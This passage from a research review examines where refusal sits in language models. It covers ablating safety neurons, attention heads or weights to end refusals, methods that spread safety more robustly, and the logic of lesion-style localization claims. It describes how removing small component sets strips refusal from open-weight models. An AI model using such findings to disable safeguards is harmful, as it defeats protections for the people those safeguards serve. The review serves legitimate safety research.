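### Spreading refusal over more components

If a few components carry most of the refusal signal, a developer can also try to spread it across more of them. Huang and colleagues, who had weakened refusal by zeroing about 50 attention heads, propose disabling heads at random at each step of safety training. The model still has to refuse without those heads, so it cannot rely on any particular few.

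Suppose a model refuses when its attention heads' combined contribution toward refusal exceeds 4, and one head supplies 3 of a total of 5. Removing that head leaves 2, so the model stops refusing. If training with dropout leads six heads to supply 1.5 each, the total is 9. Removing any three of them leaves 4.5, so the model still refuses.

Huang and colleagues report that this training spread safety over more heads and made models considerably more robust to several jailbreaks, while general ability held up. The jailbreak result is more valuable because the training did not directly prepare the models for attacks that change the prompt without removing any part of the model.

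Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) pursue the same goal with SafeNeuron, a method that locates safety neurons and freezes them during preference training. This forces the model to build redundant safety representations elsewhere. They report that models trained this way are significantly more robust when someone prunes neurons to remove refusal, and that the models keep their general capabilities. They also find that stable internal representations, shared across the model, govern its safety behavior. This finding is compatible with redundant neurons if those neurons write along the same directions in the residual stream.

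Li and Kim freeze the located components to keep safety where it is, while Wang and colleagues freeze them in SafeNeuron so that the model learns safety elsewhere. If training can build new refusal mechanisms outside the frozen components, it can presumably build ways around refusal there too, as Wei and colleagues suspected.

Both attempts at spreading safety also suggest that its location depends partly on how the model is trained. A fair test of robustness therefore has to repeat the search on the retrained model, because removing the components that mattered before retraining would show only whether the model still depends on them. The new search should also cover other kinds of component, since a model that spreads refusal over many attention heads could still depend on a small group of MLP neurons.

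### Finding a fact and changing it

Researchers studying factual knowledge had already asked whether locating a behavior shows where to intervene. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied causal tracing, a method for finding the layers where a model stores a fact. The experimenter adds noise to the subject of a sentence so that the model can no longer complete the sentence correctly, then restores the original internal vectors at one layer at a time to see which layers bring back the right answer.

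Hase and colleagues edited facts at different layers and found that edits worked hardly any better where tracing had shown a strong effect. The choice of layer alone predicted most of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result explained at most 3.2% more of the variance. Many researchers had assumed that the layers with strong tracing effects would also be the best place to edit a fact.

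This is possible because the two procedures measure different things. Tracing identifies layers that carry the fact when the model runs normally, while an edit succeeds wherever a change in the weights can alter the answer. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a change in one layer can override what another contributes. Freezing has a stricter requirement than tracing or editing, because the frozen weights have to preserve the behavior however the rest of the network changes.

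If refusal works similarly, neither the failure of freezing in Wei and colleagues' experiment nor the success of Zhao and colleagues' SN-Tune shows whether they located the right weights or neurons. The analogy is limited because editing replaces one fact at a time, while fine-tuning changes the whole model a little, and refusal covers requests on every subject. A direct test would measure, for many regions of equal size in one model, how much removing each region raises ASR and how much freezing it reduces the damage from a fixed course of fine-tuning. If the two effects were strongly correlated, developers could use removal experiments to decide what to freeze.

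## Where the studies agree and disagree

The studies disagree about whether refusal is located in the attention layers or the MLP layers, and whether it is near the input or the output. Their estimates of its size range from one attention head to several percent of a network. Much of this disagreement comes from how the researchers searched for the components involved and counted them. The table compares six of the main studies.

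| Study | Models | Unit | Score | Utility subtracted? | Share selected | Removal or addition | Outcome measure | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-chat, 13B-chat | Weight | Estimated effect on the loss for a refusal | Yes | Under 3% of weights | Removal | Refusal keywords | No random set of equal size |
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct | Row or column | Change in a layer's output on harmful queries | No | About 0.5% of rows and columns | Removal | Refusal keywords | Random set of equal size |
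| Zhou and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-chat, Vicuna-7B | Attention head | Change in first-token probabilities | No | One head, 0.006% of weights edited | Removal, mainly by uniform attention | Refusal keywords | Each head disabled in turn |
| *Perturbation Probing* | Qwen3-4B | MLP neuron | Direct effect on refusal words when the harmful keyword is misspelled | No | 0.014% of MLP neurons | Both | Logit gap, sorted answers | Random sets of equal size |
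| Li and colleagues, on image-and-text models | Ten models | Neuron | Linear probe, then effect of mean ablation | No | About 88 of roughly a million neurons | Removal | Refusal | 300 control neurons |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B | MLP neuron | Change in activation after safety training | No | 2.9% to 5.7% of MLP neurons | Addition | Cost model | Random set matched by layer |

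### Small sets with large effects

In all six studies, a small selected set of neurons, attention heads or weights had a large effect on refusal or on a measure of it. Random sets of the same size had little effect wherever researchers tested them. Wei and colleagues deleted random weights only in a separate test of the lowest-scoring weights, so their main result lacks this control.

Most components have little effect on refusal, so a randomly chosen set is likely to have little effect too. Zhou and colleagues found that a few attention heads had high scores and many had low ones. The studies' agreement therefore shows that refusal is much more sensitive to some components than to most. It does not show whether those components serve only safety, and only Wei and colleagues excluded the ones that also scored high on harmless text.

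### Converting the region sizes

The published shares for models with the Llama-2-7B architecture range from 0.006% of weights to 5.7% of MLP neurons. Because these percentages have different denominators, we can compare them by counting all the weights in each selected component and dividing by the model's total of about 6.74 billion.

Chen and colleagues selected 20,000 MLP neurons, each with 12,288 weights:

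20,000 × 12,288 ≈ 246 million, or 3.6% of the model

An attention head in this model has four matrices of 4,096 by 128 weights:

4 × 4,096 × 128 ≈ 2.1 million, or 0.03% of the model

The factor of 950 falls to about 120. The table gives the same conversion for other regions.

| Region | Published size | Weights in it | Share of all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues' single head | 0.006% of weights | 2.1 million | 0.03% |
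| Zhao and colleagues' safety neurons | About 0.5% of rows and columns | 22 million | 0.3% |
| Huang and colleagues' heads | About 50 heads | 105 million | 1.6% |
| Wei and colleagues' safety weights | 2.4% of weights | 160 million | 2.4% |
| Chen and colleagues' safety neurons | 5.7% of MLP neurons | 246 million | 3.6% |

One could instead count only the weights that an edit has to change, as Zhou and colleagues seem to have done. Zeroing the 4,096 weights in an MLP neuron's output vector disables it, so by this count Chen and colleagues' region would be 1.2% of the model. Either method is reasonable, but a comparison has to use the same one for every study.

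Published comparisons often don't measure the size of these regions in the same way. Zhao and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both describe the region found by Chen and colleagues as about 5% of the model's parameters. Zhou and colleagues report an attack success rate of 0.72 after disabling three heads (0.018% of weights), compared with 0.73 for ActSVD and 0.64 for the method of Chen and colleagues, each of which they list at about 5% of parameters. They conclude that their method is more precise by three orders of magnitude. When whole components are counted, the three heads hold 0.09% of the weights, and the region found by Chen and colleagues is only about 40 times larger.

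Even after conversion, the sizes partly reflect where each research team chose to stop. Zhou and colleagues kept their groups to about five heads. *Perturbation Probing* estimates that the effect levels off at about 37 neurons and rounds up to 50. On the HarmBench prompts, however, the refusal gap shrank by 57% with 50 neurons removed, 64% with 100 and 71% with 200.

### Attention or MLP in Llama-2-7B-chat?

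Wei and colleagues found safety easier to separate from utility in the MLP layers, while Zhao and colleagues found 77% of their safety neurons in attention. These results are compatible. Wei and colleagues took an equal share of weights from every row, so their comparison shows where safety and utility overlap, not where safety is concentrated. Zhao and colleagues did not exclude components that matter for all text, so their safety neurons may include some of these.

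The released code, which takes a fixed number of top scorers from each matrix, gives a further clue. With the settings that Li and colleagues used in their replication test, 43% of these candidates come from attention. If Zhao and colleagues used the same settings for the published result, an attention candidate was about 4.5 times as likely as an MLP candidate to be selected on all 200 harmful queries:

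(77 / 43) / (23 / 57) ≈ 4.5

Components that process any kind of text would be selected this consistently. They would also rank high for both safety and utility, an overlap Wei and colleagues saw more often in attention. The 77% may therefore reflect the same overlap that made safety and utility harder to separate in attention. Excluding the neurons that score high on harmless text and recounting the rest by matrix would test this.

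Zhou and colleagues searched only attention heads, so their finding of a decisive head doesn't show how much the MLP layers matter. *Perturbation Probing* has the opposite limitation because it scores only MLP neurons. It treats the two results as complementary and suggests that refusal in Llama models depends more on attention, citing Llama-3.1-8B, where its method worked less well than gradient-based scores. But those scores also selected MLP neurons, and removing 50 of them reduced the refusal gap by 43%, compared with 30% for the paper's own selection. MLP neurons therefore matter in that model too, and the comparison mainly shows that the paper's score missed some of the important ones.

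The dispute over a single head is mostly about the type of ablation, because Zhou and colleagues found the large effect only when they made the head's attention uniform. The heads they selected this way were more consistent across datasets than those selected by shrinking a head's output to almost zero, but heads that are especially easy to disrupt could show the same consistency.

### Early, middle and late layers

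The studies disagree about which layers matter most for safety. Removing the safety neurons in roughly the first third of Llama-2's layers nearly ended refusal, and the head that Zhou and colleagues found is also near the input. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* points to the middle of the network. The neurons found by Chen and colleagues are mostly in later layers, and the 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B are all in the last fifth of its layers.

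Different methods point to different depths. Removal tests tend to point to early layers, where any damage spreads to the rest of the network. Kwon removed the attention part of each layer of a 40-layer model in turn. Only removing it from the first layer had a clear effect, lowering refusals from 16 of 16 prompts to 11 and a measure of coherence to 0.69. Kwon attributes this to general early processing, not to a refusal mechanism. The score in *Perturbation Probing* tends to pick out late neurons, and the safety-layers method tends to pick out the layers where the model begins to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

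All three findings could be true of a model that detects a harmful request, passes that information on, and then writes a refusal. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) describes such a progression in Gemma-2-9B, from features that detect content to features for apologies and safety warnings about three-quarters of the way through the model.

The same study shows why a score based on refusal words can mislead. A judge model sorted the answers into explicit refusals, deflections (a change of subject or framing without a refusal) and everything else. After one ablation, explicit refusals of harmful prompts fell from 100% to 75%, but deflections made up 15 of those 25 percentage points. On prompts labeled "Selfref", explicit refusals fell from 65% to 40% while deflections rose from 35% to 50%. All these percentages are multiples of five, so each group may have had only about 20 prompts.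 Still, the pattern fits the result from Qwen3-4B, where removing neurons mostly replaced refusals with warnings. Components chosen for their effect on stock refusal phrases may control how a model declines more than whether it declines.

### Conflicts that remain

The studies disagree over what safety training changes, and differences in method don't fully explain why. *Perturbation Probing* compared the weights of Qwen2.5-7B with those of its instruct version. All the changes above its size threshold were in the attention matrices, and none were in the 50 MLP neurons it had located. The paper concludes that training redirects attention to send the safety signal through MLP neurons that already existed. The base model already leaned slightly toward refusal, with a gap of about 4, which training raised to about 16.

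Zong and colleagues found nearly the reverse in two other pairs of models, where the MLP weights transferred far more refusals than the attention weights. In Llama-2, refusal also largely survived when Zhou and colleagues put back the base model's attention matrices. The models may really differ. But a size threshold ignores small changes, and Lee and colleagues had argued that many tiny changes can together alter a model's behavior. Putting the base model's attention matrices into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct would test the *Perturbation Probing* account directly. If it is right, most of the added refusal should disappear.

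Results also vary within a model family. Removing the top 50 neurons reduced the refusal gap in Gemma-3 but not in Gemma-2 or Gemma-4. The ablations in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* did change how Gemma-2-9B refuses, so internal changes can alter the model's refusals even though removing those neurons didn't reduce the gap. Gradient-based scores found more effective neurons in Llama-3.1-8B but did worse in Qwen3-4B. When a method fails to find safety neurons in a model, it may be because the method is poorly suited to that model.

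It is also unclear whether a model has one safety mechanism or several. In Qwen3-4B, 47 of the 50 neurons found with one random half of a general prompt set were also found with the other half. Prompts about suicide shared only 66% of their neurons with the general set, and the general set's most important neuron was not in their top 500. Real differences of this kind could partly explain the low overlap that Li and colleagues found between datasets.

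### Models, sizes and languages without coverage

Most of the evidence comes from Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen models with no more than 14 billion weights. Herring and colleagues extended one kind of search to models with up to 72 billion, but their results don't show whether safety behavior is split between attention and MLP layers in the same way in these larger models. None of the studies compared here covers a model with more than 72 billion weights, or one whose developer keeps the weights private.

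Few studies have examined single neurons in large reasoning models. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) does so in QwQ-32B, but the neurons it covers are linked to the model saying that it is being tested, not to refusal. Its way of measuring refusal would still be useful for localization. The researchers sampled 25 answers to each prompt and compared prompts that the model refused at least 80% of the time with prompts that it answered at least 80% of the time. This comparison is based on the model's behavior, whereas most of the studies here compare harmful prompts with harmless ones and so mix refusal with recognition of harm.

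Zhao and colleagues searched for safety neurons in five languages but tested the effect of removing them only on English prompts. Wei and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues also used English prompts, so the dispute over Llama-2-7B-chat concerns refusal only in English. One could test Zhao and colleagues' claim that each language has its own safety neurons by removing the neurons found with English queries and measuring refusals in Thai. If the claim is right, the model should still refuse most of the Thai prompts it refused before.

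## What removing a component can show about where safety lies

Most of the claims about where refusal is located rest on the same kind of experiment. A research team removes a set of components, S, and the model stops refusing. The usual argument then runs as follows:

1. Removing S ends most refusals.
2. Removing random sets of the same size does not.
3. The model's other abilities survive the removal of S.
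4. Therefore the model's safety is located in S.

The first premise shows that refusal depends on S, at least under the kind of ablation used. The random sets show that the number of removed components does not explain the effect, and the surviving abilities show that the model as a whole still works. But this evidence does not establish the conclusion, which implies that S contains the mechanism for refusing and that the rest of the model does not. Three small invented models show how the inference can fail.

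### Most of the signal can remain

Suppose 1,000 units contribute to refusal. On every harmful prompt their contributions total 10, and the model refuses if the total is at least 6. The 50 strongest units supply 4.2 and the other 950 supply 5.8. Removing the 50 strongest leaves 5.8, so the model stops refusing harmful prompts even though 58% of the signal remains. Removing 50 random units takes away only about 0.5 on average, so the model still refuses. If none of the units matters for other tasks, removing the 50 strongest doesn't reduce utility either, and all three premises are true.

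Yet most of the push toward refusal comes from outside the 50 units. Removing the other 950 and keeping the 50 would also end every refusal, because 4.2 is below the threshold of 6. The experiment shows that removing a small set of units can bring the total below 6, and that these units push about 14 times as hard as the others on average, which is a difference of degree.

The attack success rate (ASR) would not show this, because it changes only when the total falls below 6. The same may have happened when Zhao and colleagues removed safety neurons.

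### Backups can hide each other

Suppose a model has two detectors for harmful requests, and either one alone can trigger a refusal. Removing one changes nothing because the other still works. A method that removes one component at a time would therefore give both detectors a score of zero, the same as components that have nothing to do with refusal.

*Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, a neuroscience paper, compares this to an orchestra. If one string player is missing, the others can usually cover, but removing the whole string section could ruin the performance. Testing components in pairs would reveal the two detectors, but a model with 350,000 MLP neurons has about 61 billion pairs. So even if refusal survives when researchers zero attention heads one at a time, as it does in some newer models, the heads may still be important.

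### A chain has several locations

In the last invented model, an attention head detects harm, an MLP neuron passes the signal on, and another attention head writes the refusal. Removing any one of the three stops all refusals. If each component has no other function, three research teams could each find a different one, confirm all three premises, and conclude that safety is located only in the component they found. They cannot all be right, so the conclusion does not follow from the premises.

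Activation patching does not settle where safety lies, because copying any one of the three activations from a harmful prompt into a run on a harmless one would cause a refusal. But it can show the order in which the components act. If activating the detector while ablating the neuron produces no refusal, the detector must act through the neuron.

Experiments on other behaviors have found several places where an edit works equally well. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) picked 24 attention heads at random and searched for the edit to each head's output that would make the model most truthful. Editing any one of five of these heads worked essentially as well as possible, yet none of the five stood out when the researchers probed the heads for information about truthfulness. If the sample is typical, editing any one of about a fifth of the model's heads would work as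 well. This result bears more on experiments that add a signal than on those that remove a component, since an optimized edit may cause a behavior through a head that normally has no part in it.

A similar problem arises when researchers edit facts in a model. Hase and colleagues used an editing method called ROME, which scored 99% on average at its usual layer and above 96% at every other layer they tested except the last. A successful edit at one layer is therefore almost no evidence that the layer stored the fact. They point out that researchers often check a localization by editing the place it suggests, without testing whether an edit elsewhere would make the same change.

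### When later layers compensate

In real language models, removing one component often changes how the others behave, whereas the invented models assume it doesn't. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-weight model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family in *The Hydra Effect*, using 1,209 factual prompts. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the logit of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer's output is replaced by its output on another prompt.

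For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because removing a layer can also disrupt the layers after it. Removing an attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more than before. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the preferred answer, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, where compensation was strongest, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. If a layer there contributed 1.0 to the logit, removing it would lower the logit by only about 0.3, which would understate the layer's contribution.

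The compensation is surprising because the developers trained this model without dropout, the technique that Huang and colleagues adapted to spread refusal over more attention heads. A model may therefore have some backups even when trained without dropout.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same behavior for single attention heads in several model families, on ordinary text. They define

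self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. It sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the model's prediction.

Part of the repair happens because the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before computing the logits. Suppose the raw score for "Sorry" is 6, of which one head supplies 1, and the size is 10. The logit is 0.6. Removing the head lowers the raw score to 5, which would give a logit of 0.50 if the size stayed the same. But removing the head usually also shrinks the residual stream. If the size falls to 9, the logit is 0.56, so the rescaling offsets more than half of the expected drop. Rushing and Nanda estimate that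 it offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider the figure imprecise.

Rescaling at this last step multiplies all the logits by the same factor, which leaves their order unchanged. If the model always chooses the word with the highest logit, the rescaling cannot change whether it refuses, so a count of refusals is unaffected. The rescaling can still distort importance scores based on logits or probabilities.

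Some apparent repair occurs without any backup, because removing a component also stops later components from cancelling part of its effect. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Here, 0.3 is the head's net effect in the intact model.

Neither study measured refusal, so it is unclear how much compensation occurs there. If the amount is similar, removing one component at a time will often make each component's contribution look smaller than it is.

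### Unusual internal states

Removal can also make a component look more important than it is. Rushing and Nanda warn that ablation may create a combination of activations that no prompt could produce, which may make the model behave erratically. They advise against zeroing, which changes the size of the residual stream most. They studied the tokens where one head in a small model mattered most. Zeroing the head's output shrank the residual stream on all of these tokens, replacing it with an average shrank the stream on 99%, and replacing it with the head's output on other text shrank the stream on 91%.

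An ablated model may stop refusing because the ablation disturbed it, not because it lacks a part it needs to refuse. In Llama-2, the result depended heavily on the type of ablation. Forcing uniform attention on one head ended many refusals, while zeroing a head mostly did not.

### Lesions in brains

Neuroscientists have long debated the same inference, because they often learn what a brain region does by observing what happens when it is damaged or silenced. The psychologist Richard Gregory first argued against it at an early meeting on cybernetics at Britain's National Physical Laboratory. In an interview with Web of Stories, he compares it to taking a part out of a radio. If the radio then howls, the missing part was not necessarily a howl suppressor, because removing it changed how each remaining part works. Similarly, a model that gives harmful answers after an ablation has not necessarily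 lost a part whose job was to prevent them.

Animal experiments show that silencing one part of a network changes the remaining parts. *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals* reports that silencing one small site had mixed effects elsewhere in the network. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes an experiment on the hippocampus, a region involved in memory. Researchers silenced the 6% of cells in one area that had been active in a place the animals associated with cocaine. Other, previously quiet cells became active, and the animals lost their preference for the place. The newly active cells may have contributed to this loss as much as the silencing did.

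Neuropsychologists make such inferences more reliable by looking for a double dissociation, in which damage to region A impairs one ability but spares another, and damage to region B does the reverse. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the standard example, in which damage to Broca's area impairs speech production and damage to Wernicke's area impairs speech comprehension.

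Most studies of safety regions report only a single dissociation, in which removing certain components ends refusal but spares other abilities. Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016), in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, explain that a single dissociation cannot distinguish a specific deficit from general damage. Suppose any damage above 10% ends refusal, while exam scores hold up until the damage reaches 40%. Removing general-purpose neurons that do 20% damage would then end refusal and spare exam scores, just as removing a safety region would. Finding a second set of components whose removal lowered exam scores but spared refusal would rule out general damage as the explanation, because general damage would always end refusal first. Li and Kim came closest to such a test when they sorted units into safety-critical and utility-critical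 groups.

Even a double dissociation does not prove that a system has separate parts. *Systemic neuropsychology*, a review, cites older research in which networks with no separable parts produced double dissociations. A second lesion can also undo the effect of the first. In the Sprague effect, damage to the visual cortex on one side of the brain impairs vision, and later damage to the superior colliculus, a structure deeper in the brain, partly restores it. The visual cortex was therefore necessary only while the colliculus was intact. Something similar could happen in a language model where some heads promote refusal and others suppress it.

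### Removing transistors from a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to a machine that engineers already understand completely. They simulated the processor of an early Atari game console, removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time, and checked whether it could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on whether the games started, removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three, and removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two.

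Some transistors were necessary for only one game, so by the usual reasoning they would be, for example, Donkey Kong transistors. Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors perform simple operations, such as addition, that are not specific to any game.

The other two games work like the utility tests in safety studies. An experimenter who tested only Donkey Kong would find at least 1,560 candidate "Donkey Kong transistors". Checking the other games would exclude the transistors that every game needs, but the remaining ones would still not be specialized for Donkey Kong. Similarly, if removing a neuron doesn't lower a model's scores on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic, the neuron might still serve many purposes that those tests don't cover.

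Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, removed each neuron and each connection from a small network that played Space Invaders. Removing neuron 0 and all 11 of its connections had little effect on the score, but cutting only its connection to itself did more damage than any other single removal. Presumably, without that connection, the neuron sent harmful signals to the rest of the network, which a removed neuron cannot do. This resembles the contrast between uniform attention and zeroing in Llama-2.

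When they removed many combinations of neurons instead of one at a time, neuron 0 turned out to be the most influential. They used the Shapley value, a measure from game theory that divides a group's result among its members. The experimenter adds the parts back in every possible order and averages what each part contributes when it joins:

value of part i = average of (score with i and the parts before it − score with only the parts before it)

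In the invented model with two detectors, let the score be 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it doesn't. Whichever detector is added first raises the score to 1, and the other adds nothing, so both backups now get credit, with an average of 1/2 each over the two orders. However, two links of a chain also get 1/2 each, because the first link adds nothing and the second completes the chain. To distinguish the two cases, the experimenter has to look at individual combinations, because one part alone is enough for refusal if the parts are backups but not if they are links in a chain.

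The main obstacle is that the number of combinations doubles with every added part. Zavaglia and colleagues needed 256 combinations for eight brain regions, and 50 neurons would require about 10¹⁵. Sampling the orders at random reduces the work, and Zavaglia and colleagues consider this approach suitable for networks of up to about 100 elements. It could therefore handle Llama-2-7B if each attention layer and each MLP layer were treated as one part, 64 in all, but the model has far too many neurons to treat each one separately.

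### What removal does support

When removing a component stops a model from refusing harmful requests, that is strong evidence that refusal is fragile, wherever it is located. If deleting 3% of the weights makes a model comply, anyone with access to the weights could do the same. A developer needs to know this before releasing the weights, whether or not other weights also contribute to refusal. Refusal is more fragile when it depends on a chain of components, because an attacker can break the chain at any of several points. Backup components make it less fragile, but only if an attacker leaves enough of them intact.

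Neuroscientists have also learned a lot from lesion studies. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* describes the patient H.M., whose ability to form new memories was severely impaired after surgery that removed mainly the hippocampus. The paper lists this direct link between damage and behavior as the method's main strength, and the influence of earlier problems as a limitation. Experiments on language models largely avoid this limitation because researchers can run the same model on the same prompts with and without a component, and can restore the component afterward.

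According to *From Action to Cognition*, lesion studies have contributed most by dividing mental abilities into their components, not by finding specialized brain areas. Removing parts of a language model has likewise helped divide refusal into components. In Qwen3-4B, ablating 50 neurons mostly replaced stock refusals with warnings, so the phrasing of a refusal can be separated from the reluctance to help. This result would be informative even if the positions of those neurons had no significance.

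The objections also have limits. Rushing and Nanda note that a few components matter far more than the rest, so partial repair will seldom change which ones researchers identify as important. Jonas and Kording say their experiment could have been more meaningful if they had isolated a single function, such as one repeated calculation. Refusal is a narrower behavior than starting a game, which uses much of the processor, but it still requires the model to understand the request.

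### Dose, patching and controls

Removal becomes more informative when researchers also measure what happens at intermediate strengths. Yin and colleagues multiplied a head's output by a factor γ, which removes the head at 0 and amplifies it above 1. In the invented model with 1,000 units, scaling the 50 strongest in this way gives

signal = 5.8 + 4.2γ

The signal falls in a straight line as γ decreases, but the model keeps refusing until γ is below 0.05, so the change would look like a switch if measured by attack success rate (ASR) alone. The signal stops falling at 5.8, and this remainder comes from elsewhere in the model. If later layers compensated for the loss, the line would bend. Amplifying the units helps test Gregory's objection. If they push toward refusal, raising γ above 1 should make the model refuse more borderline requests, whereas turning up an arbitrary radio part would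 not be expected to make the radio quieter.

We learn more by using patching as well as removal. The table shows the result each test would give in the three invented models. "Activating" a set means copying its activations from a harmful prompt into a run on a harmless one.

| Invented model | Set tested | Does removing it end refusal? | Does activating it cause refusal? | Does another small set give the same results? |
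|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The 50 strongest units | Yes | No | No |
| Backups | One detector | No | Yes | Yes, the other detector |
| Chain | One link | Yes | Yes | Yes, either of the other links |

In the first two models, removal and patching give different results, a sign that the set is not the whole mechanism or that it has a backup. The experimenter can find the chain only by searching for another set.

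Controls should include a few hundred random sets, because a single set is not enough to tell how unusual the effect of removing S is. These sets should match S in their layers and in their effect on ordinary text.

### Evidence for a claim of localization

Li and colleagues adapted their three requirements (reliability, locality and convergent identifiability) from research on editing facts in language models. The invented models show that a claim of localization also needs evidence of sufficiency and a search for alternatives. A full case that safety is located in S would therefore include evidence of five kinds:

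- Necessity: removing S makes the model comply with harmful requests, not just drop its refusal phrases. The result holds for mean ablation, or for activations taken from matched harmless prompts, as well as for zeroing.
- Sufficiency: activating S makes the model refuse a request it would otherwise answer. If the claim is about weights, transplanting those in S into a model without safety training makes it refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones.
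- Specificity: removing S has little effect on a wide range of other abilities, including long answers and harmless questions on the same subjects as the harmful ones. Removing equally active components from the same layers leaves refusal intact.
- Stability: prompts from different sources, covering different kinds of harm, lead to largely the same set. If they don't, the components common to all the sets pass the other tests by themselves.
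- No second disjoint set: when the researchers exclude every component of S and repeat the search, they find no other set that passes the same tests.

Testing the last requirement takes little more than one additional search, though how convincing a failed search is depends on the search method. This requirement may also be the hardest to meet in a layered network, because other components have to deliver information about the request to S and turn the output of S into words. If a second set passes, the two are probably stages of one process, and researchers can work out their order by activating each set while ablating the other.
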